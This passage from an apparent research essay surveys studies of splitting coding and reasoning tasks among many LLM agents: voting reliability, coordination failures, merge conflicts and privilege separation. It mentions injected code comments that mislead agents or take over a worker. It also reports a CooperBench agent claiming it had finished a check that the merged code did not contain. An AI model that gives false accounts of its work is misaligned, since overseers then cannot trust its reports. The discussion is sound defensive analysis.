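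Splitting a job into many steps also creates many chances to fail. If each step is right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result, then *s* steps succeed with probability *p*ˢ. At 99.9 percent reliability, 1,000 steps succeed about 37 percent of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In the logging example, with one edit in each of 400 files, all the edits would be right 67 percent of the time. With a million steps, there would be essentially no chance of getting them all right.

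Voting can change this dramatically. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule under which new workers keep answering the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Assume that there are only two possible answers and that each worker independently picks the right one with probability *p*. Then

*P*(right answer wins) = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

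The formula follows from a symmetry. For every sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence that the wrong answer wins. The winner has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image.

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps:

(0.001 / 0.999)³ ≈ 10⁻⁹

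A million-step task then succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. The extra work is modest, because an average step needs just over three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but it also depends on how reliable each worker is. If each worker is right 99 percent of the time, a lead of three completes a million steps only 36 percent of the time, while a lead of four completes them 99 percent of the time.

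The model also shows how finely a job has to be divided. If each worker carries out *m* steps before the vote, the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹, because long answers rarely match. At 99.9 percent reliability, groups of 100 steps cost only about 10 percent more than single steps, but groups of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times more. These figures favor long groups, since language models tend to become less reliable as their context fills up. Even so, the model suggests that very small steps are not always worth the extra boundaries.

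All of this depends on three assumptions. One is that workers make their mistakes independently. Copies of the same model often fail on the same problem, and voting then lowers accuracy. If each worker is right 40 percent of the time, a vote that continues until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared 30 workers on 55 coding tasks. At least half of the workers failed on 23 of the tasks (42 percent), so a simple majority vote would have failed on those too.

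Workers also stop being independent if they discuss a problem before voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves debates between agents out of its reliability model partly because the agents' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. An injected comment is worse, because every voter on a file reads it. Voting protects against random mistakes but does little against an attacker who can mislead all the voters at once.

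The arithmetic also holds only if software can tell when two answers agree. That is easy when each answer is one of four severity words, but two correct bug fixes may share almost no code, so somebody would have to compare what the fixes do.

Finally, the steps have to be the right ones. If the program that finds calls to `log` misses the ones inside a wrapper function, the workers can vote unanimously on every call they receive and still leave the job unfinished.

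Voting doesn't require giving any worker more write access, because the voters can all be read-only and a small program can apply the winning edit. But more workers see the file, which matters if it contains secrets.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the arithmetic on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, the reasoning models of the time did well on their own with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

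Their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without an error in November 2025, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each move went as follows:

1. A new worker received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It returned the next move and the position that would result.
3. Software discarded the answer if it had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.
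4. At least three workers answered, and more joined until one answer led by three votes. The winning position went to the next worker.

The run took at least 3.1 million model calls. The shortest answer in the first round was 256 tokens long, which suggests that the run produced at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had first tested several models on a sample of steps to find which would reach the required reliability at the lowest cost. They estimate that choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could have produced the same moves for almost nothing, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task reliably.

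Errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. Both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

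The researchers supplied the whole decomposition. The strategy in every prompt had two rules:

- If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

A worker that follows these rules never has to plan. The puzzle is also unusually easy to hand over, because the next worker needs to know only the position and the previous move. A half-finished bug hunt can't be summarized so briefly, and even OpenSSH's programmers found it messy to export the state of a login. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning and generating ideas for later.

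Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps could also improve safety, because developers can limit what each worker sees and influences. MAKER limited both. Its workers had no tools, and the software accepted only a move and a position from them.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) shows how much a supplied split can help. The task was to edit a three-dimensional scene from instructions in ordinary language, which requires identifying the objects, the operation and its values. At first, nine models did all of this themselves. Gowda then had ordinary code identify the objects and the operation whenever the request was unambiguous.

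On choosing the objects, the smallest model, with about half a billion parameters, rose from 5 to 91 percent because code was now doing the task. Seven of the other eight models, including frontier ones, also scored exactly 91 percent. The code relied on names that somebody had already given the objects. Only the task of naming unlabeled objects stayed entirely with the models, and scores on it still ranged from 67 percent for the smallest model to 100 percent for the strongest, though on only nine test cases.

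### When the model has to find the split

Most broad jobs do not come with a strategy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* describes an early language-model version of factored cognition, in which a model writes its own sub-questions and answers each one in a new context. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, go further by letting sub-problems depend on one another. The model decides whether a problem is small enough to solve directly. If not, it splits the problem and labels the parts, so that one part can refer to another's result, as in "Reverse the following list: {P-1}". It handles each part the same way, then merges the solutions.

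The method works only if every stage does. Let *d* be the chance of splitting the problem correctly, *m* the chance of merging correctly, and *u*₁ to *u*ᵥᵥ the chances of solving the *w* parts. Then

*P*(success) = *d* × *m* × *u*₁ × … × *u*ᵥᵥ

Because none of these numbers can exceed 1, splitting can beat solving the problem directly only if the chance of both splitting and merging correctly, *d* × *m*, is greater than the chance of solving it directly, *u*₀. Suppose a model splits and merges correctly 90 percent of the time each and solves each of two parts 95 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 73 percent of the time. That is a large improvement if it could solve the problem directly only 40 percent of the time, but a loss if it could do so 80 percent of the time.

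The experiments, with Llama 3 70B, followed this pattern. As the formula predicts, splitting made results worse on short problems and helped only on longer ones. One task was to take a certain letter from each word in a list and join the letters. Splitting began to help at between 20 and 50 words when the model was given examples from the same task, and at between 10 and 20 when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Another task was to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, and there splitting began to help at between five and seven words.

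The merging prompt also invited the model to fix mistakes in the parts. When a sub-problem was garbled, the model sometimes ignored the parts and solved the original problem itself, which it could do because the merging step included its description. Some of the method's ability to recover from a bad split therefore came from a step that was not narrow.

These are simple list exercises, and Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are hard to split. Other results on finding splits are promising but similarly limited. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, adjusted the depth of splitting to the difficulty of each problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, three small models gained 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and used considerably fewer tokens. In a preliminary experiment,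 Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split a multiplication and others vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split multiplication, so this is only a small step towards planning an unfamiliar job.

### Thinking that needs the whole problem

The main objection to factored cognition is that some insights may require one mind to hold the whole problem. A reviewer's irony is clear only from the full review, and a bug may lie in a mismatch between two files that each look correct. If nobody sees both files, nobody will know to ask about the mismatch. Supporters can answer that more and better sub-questions could solve this, but that is hard to test because a failed split doesn't prove that no good split exists.

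The experiments do not settle this dispute. Ought's volunteers had little practice, and Ought doubted in 2018 that its tests had reached the hardest part of the problem. MAKER does show, more narrowly, that workers with very little context can carry out an extremely long job without a mistake when somebody supplies a correct split and the answers are easy to compare.

Splitting privileges does not require splitting all the thinking, though. A planner can have read-only access to everything, while workers with narrow privileges carry out the actions. In the logging example, the planner could read all 400 files, notice that the network code retries failed connections, and write a rule that only the last failure counts as an error. A worker could then apply the rule to one file, as long as it also received the facts about retries that the rule depends on.

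The planner remains exposed to every injected comment in the repository, and one bad instruction from it could reach all 400 workers. The planner should therefore have no network access or credentials, and the harness should still restrict each edit to the four severity words.

To find a bug, the planner also needs results that it cannot get by reading. It could ask a worker to run a test in a sandbox, then study the output and decide what to try next. The planner would keep the broad context without having the privilege to run code. But it would still have to explain its theory well enough for a worker that has not read the code, and Relay's players often failed at this kind of explanation.

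## Lost context and coordination errors

The fourth premise of the argument for splitting is that a worker can do its step with the little information it receives. This can fail through lost context, when a worker lacks a fact it needs, or through a coordination error, when workers make choices that don't fit together. Coordination errors can happen even when every worker has the facts.

In the logging example, the worker on `billing.py` marks the failed connection as an error because it lacks the context that `network.py` will try the connection again. One sentence about `network.py` would have prevented the mistake.

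Suppose a failed payment leaves two records, one from `billing.py` and one from `network.py`. The worker responsible for each record has read both files and realises that one error record is enough. Each marks its own record as "debug", a level that most teams hide, and expects the other to choose "error". A failed payment then leaves no visible trace. Reading more code would not have helped, because neither worker had chosen a level when they read the files.

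Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these costs by varying what information agents had, how many agents shared a job, or how the agents communicated. None varied the agents' privileges, so the results are evidence about dividing reasoning among agents and only indirectly about narrowing their permissions.

### When the shared description is too thin

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had pairs of agents write a Python class, which bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. The two agents in each pair wrote alternate methods without seeing each other's code or exchanging messages. Software then joined the methods and ran the class's tests. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class.

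The experiment covered 51 classes and four versions of the description the agents worked from. The table shows the average share of tests passed with Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the description contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanations, data structures and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified explanations that named no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
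| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The pair's score fell by 33.6 points as the description got less detailed, but the single agent's fell by 32.8, so most of the pair's drop came from the vaguer description, which made the job harder for both. The gap between the two scores better measures how much splitting hurts performance, and it hardly depended on the description. It ranged from 29.5 to 34.8 points with Sonnet 4 and from 25.5 to 38.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

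Lost context caused part of the gap. The single agent could see the class's constructor, the code that sets up its data, while the pair had to guess its contents. In a further experiment on 50 classes, Chacón Sartori tested both the single agent and the pair with the constructor shown and with it hidden.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

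Hiding the constructor lowered a single agent's score by about 11 points and a pair's by about 15. Dividing the work between two agents lowered the score by about 16 points when both agents could see the constructor and by about 20 when neither could. By this measure, the coordination errors lowered scores somewhat more than the missing information did.

The coordination figure is probably too high for most real teams, though. Chacón Sartori instructed one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look items up by name. Two workers with identical instructions would presumably agree more often. *The Specification Gap* defends the opposing instructions by arguing that agents in practice come with different prompts and habits. It also argues that the loss was not an artefact of the instructions, because it persisted when both agents could see the same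 constructor. But the opposing instructions were still in the prompts then, so this result does not rule that out.

Chacón Sartori also tested ways to repair the damage. For 53 classes, a third agent tried to merge two halves that the pair had written from names and inputs alone into a working class. When the third agent had the same bare description, the merged classes passed 52.7 percent of their tests. Adding an automatic report of the conflicts between the halves did not change the score, but providing the full description instead raised it to 88.9 percent. The report could show that one half used lists and the other dictionaries, but the merging agent needed the full description to tell which was right.

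This recovery is less encouraging for privilege separation than it looks, because the merging agent saw both halves and could rewrite anything in them. A single agent that wrote the class from scratch scored 88.3 percent, so the two workers' drafts added no measurable benefit. Splitting a job to limit what each agent can change achieves little if one agent must then be given all the code to make it work.

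### When workers can ask each other

Chacón Sartori's pairs could not talk. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied pairs that could. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, questions about family trees and meeting schedules. They cut each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it, and gave one view to each of two copies of a model. The copies could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The collaboration tax is the resulting loss:

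tax = (score of one agent with the whole puzzle) − (score of two agents with one view each)

The study covered eleven models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to small models such as Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues also gave both partial views to a single agent, which had to combine them. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each |
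|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent lost less than 0.05 points when it had to fit the views together. Between 80 and 86 percent of the total loss appeared only when the views belonged to different agents. That larger loss still includes both lost context and coordination errors, since an agent that never asks for a fact won't have it.

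Stronger models lost less when working in pairs. The weakest lost roughly half their solo score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of a conversation:

1. *Grounding.* An agent states something that neither view contains. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mixed up the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls that did not exist.
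2. *Querying.* Neither agent asks for a missing fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked each other for one, and filled in 1 of 12 cells correctly.
3. *Integration.* The agents commit to an answer without first writing down what they jointly know. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single move in a maze and then declared the puzzle finished.
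4. *Re-derivation.* An agent accepts its partner's answer without working through it. Another copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall on a square that its own route crossed. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to notice.

About two thirds of failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage.

Sun and colleagues tested a remedy that added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to name the source of every factual claim, ask one specific question in their second message, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recompute a partner's answer before accepting it. This closed 38 percent of the gap on average, plus or minus 14 percentage points. Recomputing seems to have mattered most, because the other three instructions closed only about 10 percent of the gap without it. The conversations took slightly fewer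 turns but contained 43 percent more text.

The puzzles are artificial, but the four stages have fairly natural equivalents in programming. For instance, Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask what its partner's function returns instead of guessing from the function's name. Narrow privileges make some of this harder. The worker on `billing.py` cannot recheck a claim about `network.py` unless it can read that file or someone sends it the relevant lines. A channel without free text, like Jacob and colleagues' bug report form, would also prevent the worker from asking an unexpected question.

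### Two coding agents in one repository

Agents working on real software have much more to disagree about than agents sharing a maze. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task pairs two compatible new features, but in 77 percent of the tasks their reference solutions conflict when merged. Each agent receives one feature and its own copy of the repository. It can message its partner at any time but cannot see the partner's edits. Software then merges the two sets of edits and runs the tests for both features.

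Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent building both features. MiniMax-M2 showed a similar drop. The success rates of two smaller Qwen models dropped less, but those models also solved fewer tasks alone.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits, especially when an agent opened with a plan. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of those runs, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But being able to send messages did not significantly change how many tasks the pairs completed. In one failed run, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflict, but the combined code did not work.

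Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups:

- *Expectation, 42 percent.* An agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code would not be there. In one run, both agents announced their changes to the same part of a program, and one of them then wrote its edit as though the other had said nothing.
- *Commitment, 32 percent.* An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that the work was done, but the merged code did not contain the check.
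- *Communication, 26 percent.* The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply, and both carried on regardless.

Expectation failures are pure coordination errors, since the agent had the information but did not use it. A broken commitment is harder to classify because it leaves the partner with false information. The percentages come from one team's reading of 50 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

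Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the expectation failures because models learn to discount claims they cannot verify. This caution is sensible with strangers but hinders coordination when a partner reports an edit that only the partner can see. Training it away would create a security risk, because if an injected comment took over one worker, its partner would accept whatever that worker reported. A read-only view of the other's edits would let each worker check such claims instead.

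These three groups leave out failures of verification, which a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues includes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises the taxonomy as 14 types of failure under three headings: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The first two headings correspond roughly to lost context and coordination errors, and the third covers work that goes wrong because nobody checks it properly. In the logging example, every worker could finish its own file correctly while nobody checks whether a failed payment still produces an error record.

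More agents did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of this fall is simple arithmetic if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. Two features that each succeed independently 82.8 percent of the time will both succeed 68.6 percent of the time. At the same rate, three would succeed together 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent:

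0.828² ≈ 0.686, 0.828³ ≈ 0.57, 0.828⁴ ≈ 0.47

The measured rates are well below these, so larger groups seem to add errors of their own. The subset was also unusually easy, since pairs scored only about 25 percent on the full benchmark.

### Which jobs suffer from splitting

Whether dividing work among agents helps or hurts depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compares five ways of organising agents. The first is a single agent. In the second, workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without checking them. In the third, an orchestrator assigns work and reviews the results. In the fourth, workers debate as equals. The fifth combines an orchestrator with direct messages between workers.

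The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising the agents and one of six benchmarks. The nine models were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

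| Benchmark | One agent | Workers with an orchestrator | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
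| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One worker can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third examines their operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, however, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A team assigned one worker each to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own worker.

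The logging edits are more like the financial analysis, because no edit has to wait for another. A bug hunt seems closer to PlanCraft, yet teams with an orchestrator were only slightly worse than a single agent at fixing bugs. That comparison is rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that the typical margin of error for a single configuration is about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

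The equal budget also affects how these results apply to security. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task and teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7, so the teams had far less computation per turn. Equal budgets are the right comparison for someone who wants the best result from a fixed budget, but a company that splits a job to protect its credentials might be willing to spend more, which might reduce some of the losses.

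Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams of agents help less when a single agent is already good at the task. The benefit tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. If this pattern holds for newer models, splitting will improve performance on fewer and fewer jobs, and the case for it will rest more on safety.

### The 17-fold error figure

In the study, errors grew 17.2 times among independent workers, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. In an article for Google, Kim and Liu (2026) describe this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The current version of the paper defines it more narrowly, as an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce while working, so the figure does not mean that the team gets 17 times as many tasks wrong.

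A more direct measure is the share of tasks that fail. With *P* for the share of tasks completed,

error growth = (1 − *P* for the team) / (1 − *P* for one agent)

On average, independent workers completed 37.0 percent of tasks and single agents 46.6 percent, which gives

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 in general. Teams with an orchestrator completed 46.3 percent of tasks on average, almost the same as a single agent. Checking the workers' results appears to help, but the difference in finished work is much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

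Independent workers failed to use information established earlier in the task in 24.1 percent of cases, about as often as the worst single agents. With an orchestrator, the rate was 8.3 percent. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what appeared in 1.8 percent of cases with an orchestrator, and in 12.4 percent when workers could also message one another directly. An orchestrator that relays the important facts may therefore be safer than letting all the workers message one another, at least for teams as small as these.

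Using weaker models as workers to save money could be a mistake. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web-search benchmark, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator.

The study also fitted a 20-parameter formula to predict how well a given configuration would perform. It accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (*R*² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little to the prediction. The first version of the study reported a better fit, 0.513, from 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The current formula correctly predicts the best way to organise the agents 87 percent of the time for configurations left out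 of the fitting, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting their scores.

### Results with newer models

The models in *CooperBench* and the scaling study all date from 2025 or earlier. Later models are much better at working alone but have not consistently improved at working together.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with two on 47 of CooperBench's task pairs, using the same model for both. The single agent completed 26 pairs, and two agents using CooperBench's own two-agent set-up completed fewer. The agents could then turn repeated problems into rules, which software enforced once the agents had approved them. One rule requires a reviewer to check any change to a shared interface against its written description and current test results. With this system, two agents completed 28 pairs.

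Du and colleagues also found faults in 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs and excluded those pairs from their full run. A single agent would probably fail faulty tasks about as often as two agents would, so these tasks may have lowered both scores in the original study without much changing their ratio.

The maintainers' figures from May 2026 show a smaller loss from pairing agents than the original study did. On the CooperBench (2026) results page, pairs that shared a version-control system passed 51 percent of tasks, compared with 56 percent for a single agent. A team with a leader, a common task list and a shared notepad passed 61 percent. The original pairs had no shared version control, so the improvement may come from better tools as well as better models.

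Teams can have a clear advantage on longer jobs. Du and colleagues ran ten software projects three times each with GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They grouped related tests and counted a group only if the merged code passed every test in it.

| Arrangement | Groups of tests passed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents that review one another's work | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
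| The same team with software that helps choose each action | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The most informative comparison is between the single agent and the structured team without the rules. The team scored almost six points higher and used only about a quarter more tokens, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain. However, all the success rates are low, and most groups of tests failed under every arrangement.

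Agents did better when software enforced the rules than when they could only read them. In a separate experiment, new GPT-5.6 Terra agents passed 25.4 percent of the tests without inherited rules, 34.6 percent when they could read the rules, and 41.2 percent when software also enforced them. This fits the earlier evidence that limits outside the model are more reliable than limits in a prompt.

Two other benchmarks suggest that coordination depends on the model, but not simply on how capable it is. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests teams in simulated physical environments. Average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes for each other in a shared store. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its trials,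 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model, did so in all 40 of its trials. Claude Sonnet 5 coordinated in only 4 of 50 in the replication. The main difference was whether a model wrote anything in the store. A team therefore cannot assume that a model that is better at programming will also be better at telling its partners what it has done.

### Reading more without writing more

The obvious remedy for lost context is to let each worker read more. This widens the worker's permissions, but a worker that can read all 400 files and write to only one still cannot damage the other 399. It can, however, leak more and may come across more injected comments. Denying it access to secrets and the network limits leaks. Sending it only the relevant extract, such as the few lines of `network.py` that retry a failed connection, limits both leaks and exposure to injected comments.

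The two workers that both chose "debug" needed someone to decide beforehand that `network.py` would record the failed payment as an error. Reading more would not have helped them. Chacón Sartori's experiment gives some support for making such decisions in advance. When the description told the agents to add records to a particular list, both generally used a list, even the agent instructed to prefer dictionaries. A gap remained even with the full description, so these decisions do not prevent every conflict.

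Narrow write access may prevent some coordination errors, since a worker that can change only `billing.py` cannot overwrite another worker's edit to `network.py`. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the code into separate areas before the agents start, and merging a change to a shared function before the code that relies on it. The plan depends on agents staying within their areas, which a harness could enforce. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that would enforce these areas and could adjust them as work proceeds, but leaves its main test, on 30 CooperBench feature pairs, to future work.

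The original *CooperBench* results give reason to expect only a modest benefit from assigning workers separate files. Messages between paired agents reduced conflicting edits, but the pairs completed no more tasks. Separate files prevent two workers from changing the same line, but one worker can still write `log("warning", msg)` while another changes `log` to accept only numeric levels.

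## Putting the results together

The software that combines workers' edits, usually the version-control system Git, compares text. It reports a conflict when two edits touch the same lines and otherwise merges them. It would not detect that one worker passes `log` a word while another makes it accept only numbers. The fifth premise of the argument for splitting is that the benefit outweighs the work of combining the results, and much of that work comes from problems that a text comparison cannot find.

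Programmers call these semantic conflicts: the edits fit together as text but not in what they do. Suppose `find_customer(id)`, defined in `customers.py`, returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when no customer has that number. The worker on `customers.py` makes the function raise an error instead and updates every existing caller. Meanwhile, in a separate copy of the repository, the worker on `billing.py` adds a new caller:

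```
customer = find_customer(id)
if customer is None:
    open_account(id)
```

Both workers' tests pass, because the `customers.py` worker's copy does not contain the new caller and the `billing.py` worker's copy still contains the old function. In the merged code, the error stops the program before it reaches the check, so no new customer can open an account. Both workers acted sensibly on what they could see, and neither exceeded its grant.

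Rerunning the billing tests on the merged code would expose the problem if they call the real function. Programmers often replace it with a stand-in that returns a fixed value, here `None`, and then the tests pass even though the code is broken. A compiler can catch a call to a function that no longer exists, but in many languages it would miss this problem because a function's declaration does not show that it may raise an error.

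### Tracking reads as well as writes

Databases have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because many users read and change the same records at once. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a paper released in October 2026 for a 2027 journal volume, apply that experience to agents. They argue that most orchestrators record which task runs after which, but not what each task reads and writes. They call the things a task reads and writes its footprint. If task *i* reads the set *R*ᵢ and writes the set *W*ᵢ, then tasks *i* and *j* conflict when

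*W*ᵢ ∩ (*R*ⱼ ∪ *W*ⱼ) ≠ ∅ or *W*ⱼ ∩ (*R*ᵢ ∪ *W*ᵢ) ≠ ∅

Conflicting tasks have to run in a definite order, while the rest can run in parallel. Git detects only some overlaps between *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ. It can't detect the `find_customer` conflict because that conflict is between one worker's write and another's read.

Running tasks in order is not always enough. In one of the paper's examples, workers remove an outdated argument from a central class in Django, a widely used web framework. One worker changes the class and deletes a stored value that went with the argument, and three others then update the code that uses the class. Another worker's code relies on the deleted value in a debugging routine nobody had planned for, and the failure appears only when the final tests reach that routine. Two of the workers also edit the same test file. The merge keeps one version of the set-up code, and the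 tests still pass but check the wrong thing.

Mraz and colleagues ran four coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as planners and workers, averaging five runs of each.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fix a pattern-matching bug, given its cause and the files to change | Workers without any coordination finished up to 2.4 times faster and about 26% more cheaply, and repaired one another's faults |
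| Fix a mathematical error, given only its symptoms | Every plan was defective, however the workers ran |
| Fix a fault in merging media objects, where workers had to exchange information | Every plan was defective, however the workers ran |
| Make the Django change, using a plan written by a person | One worker at a time made no errors. Parallel workers took about 40% less time, saved no tokens and broke the code |

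For the Django change, they then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies. The repaired plan produced correct code 1.23 times as fast as using one worker at a time, with about the same number of tokens. This saved about 19 percent of the time, roughly half of what the faulty plan had seemed to save, and doesn't seem to count the failed run that revealed the dependencies. Four tasks are too few to tell us much about typical savings. In these tasks, parallel work added few tokens when the instructions already contained the important facts, and no way of scheduling the workers made up for a bad plan.

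An orchestrator that tracks footprints automatically is still a proposal. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what an agent will read until it has read it. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tools, which is safe but would report false conflicts whenever an agent opens a long file to read one line.

Narrow grants would help here. A worker cannot read or write outside its grant, so the grant limits its footprint, and an orchestrator could list the possible conflicts before any worker starts. This list would be useless if every worker could read the whole repository, the obvious fix for lost context, because every worker could then conflict with every other.

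### Records instead of messages

Tracking detects a conflict after a worker has read something. Another approach makes workers write down what they rely on. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which coding agents communicate only through structured records, called artifacts, instead of sending one another messages. The harness acts on those records itself.

A knowledge artifact holds a finding, the code it applies to and, optionally, a short test of the finding. One worker might record that a function returns `None` for an unknown user. When another worker opens that function, the harness shows the finding alongside the code, so neither worker has to remember an earlier message.

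A contract artifact states a function's name, its inputs and what it returns. The harness uses it in three ways:

1. It creates placeholder functions, so that other workers can write code that calls the function before the real one exists.
2. It compares the finished function with the contract, without running the code, and rejects a mismatch.
3. If the contract changes, it alerts every worker that has registered as relying on the function and does not let them finish until they have read the new version.

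The third rule could have prevented the `find_customer` failure if the worker on `customers.py` had recorded the change and the worker on `billing.py` had registered. The comparison in the second rule might have missed the change, since the function's name and inputs stayed the same.

Xue and colleagues tested the protocol with five models and teams of three workers, on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole Python project from a written description. The two figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the relative improvements that Xue and colleagues report.

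| Arrangement | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% |
| Team with free messages | about 41% |
| Team with an integrating agent | about 48% |
| Team using artifacts only | 52.1% |

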